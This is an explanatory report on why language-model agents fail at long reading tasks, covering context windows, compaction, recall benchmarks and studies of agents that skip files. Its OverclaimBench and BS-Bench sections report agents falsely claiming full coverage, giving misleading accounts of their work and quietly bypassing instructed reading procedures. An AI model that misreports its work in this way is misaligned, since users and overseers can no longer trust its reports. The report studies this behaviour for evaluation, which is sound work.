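# Context-window limits and long-chain retrieval in language models: recall failure or unread content

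## What a context window is and how a long reading task can fail

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion of about 1.33 tokens per word for English prose. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby* is roughly 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* 753,000. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process in one call, including the instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents and the reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists 1 million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the rest.

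Companies and researchers now give such models long reading jobs, such as checking every file in a code repository or adding up figures scattered over a hundred reports. Some of these jobs fail, with the system stopping halfway, reporting that it has run out of room, or returning a wrong answer. Often the model never received the text, although people usually blame the failure on the model forgetting what it had read.

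### How text enters the context

An agent is a language model working in a loop with software, called the harness, that carries out actions for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, leaving the earlier text unchanged, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

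The model cannot read the disk directly, so text from a file is loaded only when it enters the context, either because someone pasted it into the prompt or because a tool returned it. A file is not loaded if the context contains only its name from a directory listing, or only a single figure that a script computed from it.

A command to read a file may load only a small part of it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its own models, each call to the reading tool returns at most 25,000 tokens by default. If the file is longer, the model receives the first page and a notice that the view is partial. The search tool returns only the paths of matching files unless the model sets it to return the matching lines. If a shell command prints too much, the model receives a short preview and a path to the rest. The model can also hand part of the job to a subagent, which is another run of the loop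 with its own context window. The main agent then receives only the subagent's final report, not the text the subagent read.

### How text leaves the context

Since each round adds to the prompt, a long enough job fills any window. This is called exhaustion, and when it happens, either some text must be removed or the run ends. Anthropic's interface rejects a prompt that is longer than the window. On recent models, if a reply reaches the limit before it is finished, the interface cuts it off and returns a stop code for reaching the context-window limit.

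Most harnesses act before that point. Truncation, the crudest remedy, drops the oldest material. Compaction replaces earlier context with a shorter summary, though some software uses the word more loosely. *Compaction*, a chapter in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, Inspect, lists several methods under that name and puts the default trigger at 90% of the window. One method has a model summarise the conversation so far. Another deletes old tool results and keeps the latest three by default. A third, called trimming, is a form of truncation that keeps 80% of the messages and discards the oldest. Anthropic's *Context editing* also describes clearing the oldest tool results first, on the reasoning that the model has finished with them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes summaries that cover only the older turns.

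All of these lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a tool to toss a coin repeatedly and must later name the outcome of one particular toss. A fixed-length summary eventually can't hold every outcome. A harness can keep the full record on disk so that the agent can search for what the summary lost. Otherwise, the agent has only what it wrote down before the earlier text was removed.

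How much this matters varies by model. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a harness for questions about whole books in which the agent's saved notes carry its findings past each reset. GPT-5.5 answered 56.7% of the questions correctly with the full book in its prompt but 13.1% in the harness, where it never wrote a note. The missing notes cannot fully explain this drop, because GLM-5.3 also wrote no valid notes in pilot runs and still scored 69.3% in the harness, compared with 74.3% with the full book. Still, a model's score on a long reading task always depends partly on the software around it.

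### The 100-file example

The rest of this report uses the example of a folder with 100 files of 5,000 tokens each. Each file contains one number, the name of the next file, and filler (text that adds length but isn't needed for the answer). The agent has to report the total of the 100 numbers.

An agent that opens every file loads 500,000 tokens. That fills half of a 1-million-token window, so nothing needs to be removed, but it is two and a half times the size of a 200,000-token window. On the smaller window, with the trigger at 90%, the harness would intervene at about the 36th file, when the context reaches 180,000 tokens. If it then kept only the last three tool results, the numbers from the first 33 files would remain in the context only where the agent had already written them, or a running total, into its own messages.

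The agent can also do this task with far fewer tokens. If each number sits on a line with a recognisable label, one search across the folder returns 100 lines of about 20 tokens each, or some 2,000 tokens. The agent has then loaded only 0.4% of the text and may well give the right total. If the numbers follow a rule, a few files might be enough. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent read much of the text.

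### Five causes of a wrong or missing total

Suppose the agent's answer is 315 too low. Several failures could give the user this same wrong figure. The window may have filled, and compaction may have removed one file's number before the agent noted it. The number may never have entered the context, because the agent searched for digits and one file spelled its figure out in words. The number may have been in the context all along, but the model could not retrieve it when needed, which is a recall failure in the strict sense. The model may have retrieved all 100 numbers and added them incorrectly. Or the agent may have stopped one file short, with plenty of room left in the window, and reported the sum it had.

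A missing total doesn't show why the task failed either. An agent that says it has run out of room may have done so (real exhaustion) or may still have room left (apparent exhaustion). In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in experiments on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They sort failures into runs where the model gave up, claiming it had too few resources, and runs where it tried the puzzle but got the moves wrong. All of their puzzles fitted well within the models' token limits.

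Reading the answer more closely does not help much in telling whether a model read a file. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions about method, such as opening files one at a time, and gave nine raters only the text that the models had produced. The raters identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, and they agreed with one another only slightly. The experiment was small and used old models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The problem still applies, though, because a sentence claiming that the agent read a file looks the same whether or not it is true.

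A tester who has the log of tool calls, tool results and token counts can settle most of this.

| Cause | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| The window filled | Token counts close to the window's size, then a compaction, cleared tool results, an overflow error or a stop code naming the window |
| Some text was never loaded | No tool result contains the missing number |
| The model did not recall loaded text | The number is in the prompt of the final call, but absent or wrong in the model's working |
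| The model combined the values wrongly | All 100 values are correct in the working, and the sum is wrong |
| The agent stopped with room left | The last call's token count is far below the window's size, and files remain unopened |

The causes can overlap. An agent that stops after 60 of 100 files, with room left in its context window, has also failed to load the other 40, but only because it stopped early.

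An agent's coverage is the share of the assigned files or lines that it loaded. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compute coverage from the transcript alone, on review tasks whose files fit inside the context window of every model they tested. They count a file as touched once a tool result contains at least one line that occurs in no other file, and they separately calculate the fraction of these unique lines that the agent loaded. The two measures can differ widely. In the 100-file example, the single search touches every file but loads almost none of the text. Smyth and colleagues also combine what subagents read with what the main agent read. That suits a study of whether any agent read the text, but a study of recall has to separate the two, because text in a subagent's window was never in the main agent's.

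UK AISI's Inspect keeps every message in its history after a compaction, including those the model no longer receives, so finding a number in the log does not prove that the model still had it when it answered. The tester has to reconstruct the prompt of the final call to find out. This is only partly possible with OpenAI's server-side compaction because the compacted item is encrypted, so the log shows that a compaction took place but not what survived it.

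A run can also end on a limit other than the context window. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* caps a whole run at about 500,000 tokens, summed over all calls. Each call resends the growing prompt, so an agent opening the 100 files one by one would use 5,000 tokens on the call after the first file, 10,000 on the call after the second, and so on. It would pass the cap on the call after the 14th file, with only 70,000 tokens in its context. Someone who saw only "token limit reached" could easily mistake this for a full window.

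Recall failures and faulty sums are the hardest pair to tell apart. If the model writes out its 100 values before adding them, the tester can check each one against the files. If it writes only the total, the log doesn't show which failure occurred, and the tester has to run another test, such as asking the model separately for one file's number.

### Needle tests

Before agents were common, researchers mostly studied models that received the whole text at once. Context windows were growing quickly, but a model that accepts a long input does not necessarily use it well. Mai and Attia give this as the reason for testing the ability directly in *HELM Long Context*. The needle-in-a-haystack test became the standard tool. The tester hides one fact, the needle, in a long unrelated text, puts all of it in the prompt and asks for the fact, then repeats this with the needle at different depths and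 the text at different lengths. The 2023 slides *LLM Context Length Testing* report the best-known early results. GPT-4, tested at 15 depths and 15 lengths up to 128,000 tokens, began to miss the fact in long texts when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 lost accuracy as the text grew towards 200,000 tokens. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* packages the same procedure so that testers can run it on other models. The test isolates recall because the whole text is already in the prompt and the model does not have to combine facts. It is also easy, because it is what Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, describes as simple lexical retrieval, meaning that the model can largely match words in the question to words in the text.

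### Four views of the failures

Researchers and developers explain failures on long reading tasks differently. Anthropic's documentation states one common view, that models lose track of text as the context fills. Smyth and colleagues supply the main evidence for another, that agents never load much of what users ask them to read. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens a task needs. This pattern is informally called context anxiety, though the term is not a claim about feelings. Belcak and colleagues hold that selective reading is a sound method and that a large input does not by itself require a long context.

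## The view that models lose track of text as the context fills

When a tester pastes a whole text into the prompt, the model doesn't have to search for content or open files. If its answers still get worse as the text gets longer, unread content can't be the reason. Such experiments are therefore the best evidence against blaming shortcuts for failures on long reading tasks. Researchers have run them since 2023, and most have found a decline. They disagree about its shape and cause, and the newest models show almost no decline on one of the main tests.

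### Early tests: position, then difficulty

The concern predates chatbots. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites 2018 work showing that LSTMs, an earlier type of language model, used text less precisely the further back it lay. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document up and down the stack. In a second task, the models had to find the value paired with a given key in a long structured file. Accuracy was best when the relevant item was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Moving a document changes neither the length of the input nor the difficulty of the question, so the models were failing to use text that they had.

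The exact curve has not held generally. *HELMET* (Yen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and the needle at six evenly spaced depths. Models mostly did best when the needle was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with the needle in the middle than at the start, the opposite of what the original curve predicts.

Later benchmarks made the task harder instead of changing where the needle was placed. In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues published RULER, which has 13 tasks in four categories that Mai and Attia list as retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. Multi-hop tracing means following a chain of references, such as a variable whose value is copied from another variable. Aggregation means combining material from many places. A model can therefore pass a simple needle test and still fail much of RULER.

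NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes the matching words between the question and the needle. In one item, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores fall markedly as the input grows. However, 72.4% of the question–needle pairs need outside knowledge of this sort, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as retrieval. Hong, Troynikov and Huber make this criticism in *Context Rot* and designed their own experiments to avoid the problem.

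### Chroma's study of 18 models

*Context Rot*, a 2025 study by Chroma, gave the decline its popular name. Chroma benefits if long prompts look unreliable, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that developers needn't send a model everything. One of the study's three authors is Chroma's chief executive. The company released the code, so others can rerun the experiments. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

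Hong and colleagues kept the task constant and changed only the amount of text around it. Their needle experiments used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, with essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers as the haystack. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. For each question, the researchers wrote eight needles that all answered it, in wording that ranged from close to the question's to quite distant. They measured this closeness with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

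The models' accuracy fell faster with length when the needle's wording was less like the question's. The better models did well even on these needles in short inputs, so the needles themselves weren't too hard, and only the added text can explain the drop. Hong and colleagues found that the needle's position had no notable effect in this experiment, which is further evidence against a fixed weak spot in the middle of the input.

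They then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. One attributed the best writing tip to a college professor instead of a classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

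All 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences. This is surprising because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Hong and colleagues offer no explanation, but the result means that two tests of the same length can give different scores just because their filler differs.

The experiment closest to ordinary use had models answer 306 questions about past conversations from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato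 saplings. It replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although they were in its prompt. A user who saw this reply from an agent would probably conclude that it had never opened the right file.

In the last experiment, the models had to copy a text consisting of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They copied less accurately as the text grew. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early, and some produced words that were not in the text. The reply has to be as long as the input, so this experiment tests long writing as much as long reading and is weaker evidence about recall than the needle experiments.

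### Length without distraction

Chroma's results leave open whether the models failed to find the relevant text or found it and then used it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They separated the evidence from the question in short problems that models normally solve, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming exercises, and adding up three of 50 listed variables.

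In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only a word-for-word copy as a success. With 30,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses shrank but did not disappear. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48% on the variable sums, and Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost 30% on the mathematics. In one example, the problem gave x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model retrieved the value of x2, writing that it was 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

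Moving the evidence to the end, directly before the question, did not solve the problem either. With 30,000 spaces in front of the evidence, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%.

In the strictest control, the researchers masked the filler, which excluded it from the model's calculations. Accuracy still fell on every task, even though the model worked from the same words as in the short version and only the gap in position between the evidence and the question had changed.

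| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

This is the best evidence that a long context can do harm even when nothing is missing and nothing competes for the model's attention. It comes from only two small models, though, because masking requires access to a model's internals. Du and colleagues could run only the blank-space test on commercial models, where losses were mostly much smaller. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every variable sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics, while Gemini gained 6. Claude reportedly fell 67.6 points on multiple choice, far more than any other commercial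 model, but its results for two other tasks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The claim of perfect retrieval rests on the small models, because the researchers didn't measure recitation on the commercial ones, which sometimes refused to recite.

If length itself lowers accuracy, shortening the prompt should raise it. Du and colleagues had the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only this recitation. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had less to gain, since its accuracy on one of RULER's question-answering tasks fell only from 71.2% with 4,000 tokens to 63.2% with 128,000. Reciting first raised the 63.2% to 65.4%.

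These results complicate the idea that models forget. In the 100-file example, a model with this weakness might quote any of the 100 numbers on request and still return a wrong total, so a tester who asked only for single numbers would miss the problem.

### MRCR and GraphWalks

Developers now mostly report two harder tests. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses a long synthetic conversation in which the user repeats a request several times and gets a different reply each time. The model must then reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of returning the second poem about tapirs. Matching a keyword helps little because every poem about tapirs contains it, so the model must also keep track of the order. The eight-needle version has eight near-identical items, and v2 is the second release of OpenAI's version of the test.

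In GraphWalks, the prompt contains a long list of connections between points whose names are meaningless strings of characters. Some questions ask the model to do a breadth-first search from one point, finding all the points one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. Each step depends on the one before. Other questions ask for a point's parents, the points that link directly to it. The connections the model needs may be anywhere in the list. Testers score the answer by F1, which falls when the model leaves out correct points or includes wrong ones.

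In spring 2026, MRCR results seemed to confirm that long windows were long mostly in name. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, collected scores for models with 1-million-token windows and found enormous differences between them. It also shows that a short window can make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.2's results had looked nearly perfect, but they stopped at 256,000 tokens, and the decline became visible only when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on longer inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, most of that decline had disappeared by September.

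| Model | Input length in tokens | MRCR v2, eight needles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

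GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5%. Willison (2026), in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long contexts. These figures are each model's best result across all reasoning settings, so a user on the default setting may see lower scores. Companies also test their models under different conditions, so a gap of a few points between two companies' models means little. But the rise from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months, within one company's models, is far too large to be explained by differences in test conditions.

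GraphWalks shows more of a decline. In June 2026, Agentpedia, a site that summarises model releases, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first searches with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the simpler questions about parent nodes, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports GraphWalks scores of 96.2% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but it does not give the length of the inputs, so these two figures can't be compared with the Claude scores.

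GPT-6 Astra's retrieval is nearly perfect, but it is much weaker at using what it retrieves. These two results are consistent with Du and colleagues' finding on a larger scale, but GraphWalks is poor evidence on this point. As Hong and colleagues note, a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger graph, so the search itself gets harder. Some of the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost between 256,000 and 1 million tokens may have nothing to do with context length.

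It is unclear how the latest models do on either test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists most of the published evaluations of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, but includes neither MRCR nor GraphWalks. Anthropic had already reduced the long-context section of its Fable 5.1 system card to one test, ProgramBench. Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, below Claude Opus 5.5's 91.2%, but a programming benchmark can't show whether a model missed points because it lost track of text or because it programmed badly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from November, has sections on professional work, computer use, code style and cybersecurity, but none on long contexts.

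A model with a very high score can still fail on long jobs. If it recalled each of the 100 numbers in the example correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 100 right in only 37% of runs.

### Why longer inputs might do harm

One proposed mechanism is that attention is spread over too many tokens. For each token it writes, a model gives every earlier token a relevance score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that one relevant token scores 10 higher than each of n others. Its share is then e^10 / (e^10 + n), or 96% when there are 1,000 other tokens, 18% when there are 100,000 and 2% when there are 1 million. These percentages aren't predictions, because real models run many such calculations in parallel and in layers, and training can widen the difference in scores.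 But the example shows why adding text could make a model miss a fact that is still in its context, and why distractors, which also get high scores, would do more harm than unrelated text.

Another possible cause is position encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of its tokens. Llama and Mistral use a method that makes the attention score between two tokens depend partly on how far apart they are. If distances of 30,000 tokens were rare in a model's training, its scores at that distance may be unreliable. Developers often modify the method to give a model a longer window than it was first trained on. Hong and colleagues did this in their tests of Qwen models, extending the window from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens.

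Du and colleagues' controls give some support to both mechanisms. When they masked the filler, the models could not attend to it, so the remaining losses more likely came from the distance between the evidence and the question. When they put the evidence right next to the question with blank spaces in front, that distance did not grow, so the losses more likely came from attention going to the spaces. Neither mechanism alone explains both results. The masked prompts were unlike anything the models had met in training. Llama lost 50 points on the programming exercises with masked filler but only 19.4% with blank spaces, so part of the loss may come from the odd input and not from length as users would encounter it.

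A third explanation is that models see too few training examples in which the answer depends on a detail deep inside a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports a direct test, in which researchers trained Mistral 7B on questions built so that the answer depended on a passage of about 128 tokens, or on several such passages together, within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After this training, the model lost considerably less information from the middle of long texts. This is good evidence that training can repair the weakness, at least in one small model. The result doesn't rule out the other mechanisms, because the same training also gives a model practice with long distances and with ignoring irrelevant text.

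The rapid rise in MRCR scores also fits the training explanation better than the idea that all models must get worse as the context grows. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in several kinds of training but does not say which of them improved the long-context results. Nobody has published masking experiments on a model of that size, so the causes in current models are still largely inferred from small ones.

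### What pasted text leaves out

Pasting the full text into the prompt fixes coverage at 100%, so the test measures how often a model makes mistakes when it has all the text, but not how often an agent obtains all the text.

An agent's context also differs from a haystack of essays. Search results resemble the query, so an agent that searches a lot may fill its context with the near-matches that did the most harm in Chroma's study. But an agent that opens only a few files works with a much shorter context, where recall is usually good, and it can reopen a file to check a number. Pasted-text tests could therefore understate or overstate an agent's recall failures.

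The model in these tests does not decide which files to open, how much of each to read or when to stop, so even a perfect score on MRCR is no evidence that an agent would make those decisions well.

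## The view that agents never load much of what they are asked to read

An agent that chooses which files to open can leave some of them unread. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks that measures how often this happens. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in four out of five of those runs they claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files. Other studies also find that agents skip text, though each measures something slightly different. Researchers have tested few of the proposed explanations.

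### Five tasks that fit in the window

Each OverclaimBench task gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. Three folders contain code and two contain documents.

| Task | What the brief must cover | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
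| Release check | Whether a payments service is ready to ship | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sprint planning | Which items in a software team's backlog to do next | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |
| Proof review | Whether a collection of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |

Smyth and colleagues chose these sizes so that a full window could not explain unread files. Among the eight commercial models, Grok 4.6 had the smallest window, at 500,000 tokens. The proof review takes up 76% of it, and the other tasks take up 27% or less. The proof review is a less certain case because the agent's reasoning and any repeated reads also take up room. For the other four models, which have open weights, Smyth and colleagues could not rule out an effect of context limits.

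The commercial models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each of the 12 models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient, since the agent only has to see one line unique to that file. The agent therefore saw no unique lines from any file logged as untouched.

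### How much the agents loaded

No model touched every file in even half of its runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Share of the other runs that claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% |
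| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0% | 85% |

By a stricter measure, only 19.3% of all runs loaded every unique line. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% loaded less than half of the lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but loaded 57% of their lines. It reported that it had read all 240, and the run counts as complete under the lenient rule. It also found all three planted defects.

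The security audit is the best evidence that context-window size was not the problem, because its whole folder takes up less than 2% of the window for most of the commercial models. In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and reported that it had read the full source code. Three of the four files with planted defects were among the 59 it never opened, and its brief mentioned none of the four defects.

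### What the agents reported

In the 774 runs where an agent left a file untouched, it explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%, did not disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues give, Claude Sonnet 5 loaded text from only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the release check. Compiling a file shows that its code is well formed but puts none of it in the model's context, and Terra had never opened 85 of the files. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one proof review that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its findings.

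Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed to have reviewed all of it about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. These claims are therefore not mostly small exaggerations by agents that missed a file or two.

Software computed the coverage figures from the logs, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into claims, omissions and admissions. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only implied it. Repeating the judgement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but the 67.9% figure does not depend on the model's judgements.

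### Whether skipping files changed the result

An agent could skip half the files and still find everything important, so Smyth and colleagues planted defects to check for this. Before running any agents, they listed the lines needed to identify each defect, and they counted a defect's evidence as loaded only if all of those lines appeared in tool results. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had loaded all the evidence and 1.8% when they had loaded only part of it or none.

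The comparison between types of report is harder to interpret.

| Type of run | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects. Many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were harder to spot, so the table partly reflects differences between the tasks. For the same reason, the 1.8-fold difference between runs that falsely claimed a complete review and runs that touched every file does not cleanly measure the harm done by skipping files. An admission still helps the user, who then knows that the brief may be incomplete.

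Agents also failed to report 16.8% of the defects whose evidence they had loaded. Smyth and colleagues found a possible cause other than recall failure. They asked a model to sign off a single defective proof. In some runs the model approved it and described the faulty step by writing out the correct argument instead of the one in the file. The context held only one short file, so length can't explain the mistake. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and filled in what usually comes next. In a review of 240 files, a tester could easily mistake this for forgetting.

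### Dividing the files among subagents

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks. They told the models to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600. Coverage again includes what the subagents loaded.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
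| Average share of unique lines loaded | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 | 195 |
| Share of those runs that claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The same models read much more of the same folders when they divided the work, so they could have read more of the files they skipped. The last row covers only the runs that remained incomplete, so it doesn't show that delegation made the reports less honest overall. The total number of misleading runs fell from 276 to 183. The main agent also receives only the subagent's report, so it may have no direct evidence that the subagent skipped a file.

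The wording of the prompt seems to matter even when agents don't use subagents. In the prohibited condition, one sentence told agents to do all of the work themselves. Claude Opus 5 then touched every file in 72 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 100 in the main experiment, where it also used no subagents. The count rose from 22 to 39 for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 41 to 53 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 18 to 25 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Smyth and colleagues did not design the two sets of runs for this comparison, so the increases could have another cause. If the added sentence did cause them, the rates in the main experiment reflect the prompt as much as the model.

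### How far the OverclaimBench figures generalise

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make agents skip files. They used large folders, nested directories and defects whose evidence lay in several files, partly because agents did not reliably skip files in simpler collections. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. The results show that current agents often skip files in demanding reviews, but Smyth and colleagues warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

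The experiment has only five tasks, and running them more times can't make up for that. Smyth and colleagues have also kept the files private so that future models cannot train on them, and outside researchers need approval to repeat the experiment exactly.

A one-page brief also doesn't always require reading everything. A person planning two weeks of work from 519 documents might reasonably skim most of them, and Belcak and colleagues defend selective reading as a method. That defence justifies an agent leaving files unread, but not reporting that it read them.

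### When the user says how to read

Shin used BS-Bench, a benchmark released in May 2026, for the experiments on instructions about method. In the main example, an auditor tells an agent to open each of 50 files individually. The agent agrees but then summarises them all in one batched call. If the call returns only a summary, the text of the files never enters the context.

In the first experiment, six models each handled a set of 50 files ten times under each of four prompts. Under the default prompt, no model read the files one by one in any of the 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but bypassed it.

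The 0% figure is less damning than it seems, because Shin's main text gives the default wording only as "check these files", which does not itself ask for individual reads. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance rose to between 90% and 100% for four of the six models, but Llama 3.3 70B complied in only 10% of sessions. GPT-4o never complied with the explicit prohibition, but complied 62% of the time when the prompt appealed to the authority of a senior auditor. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the results are so erratic and each combination of model and prompt was tested in ten sessions.

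Shin then removed the batch tools, and compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini complied every time, while Llama complied only 24% of the time. The models could evidently read files one at a time, and most did so when there was no easier way.

Smaller changes also worked. When the task required a report on each file before moving to the next, five of the six models complied in at least half of their sessions. A single mid-session correction restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Users can therefore fix much of the problem, but they would need to look at the log to notice it.

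OverclaimBench is better evidence about current agents than BS-Bench, which has a single author and tested older models. Shin's experiments are useful mainly because they changed one condition at a time, which OverclaimBench did only for subagents.

### Whether the text gives skipping away

Shin also claims that nobody can detect the problem from an agent's text alone, whether the reader is a person or a model. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If b is what the agent did, y is the text it wrote and f(y) is any verdict based on that text, then

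I(b; f(y)) ≤ I(b; y),

where I is the amount of information that two things share. In other words, no analysis of a text can extract more information about the agent's actions than the text contains.

This is correct, but it does not establish how much information the text contains. Shin's proof concerns the part of the behaviour that remains after subtracting the best prediction based on the text, and by definition the text can't reveal that part. If agents that skipped files always wrote vaguer reports, a careful reader could catch most of them, and the theorem would still hold.

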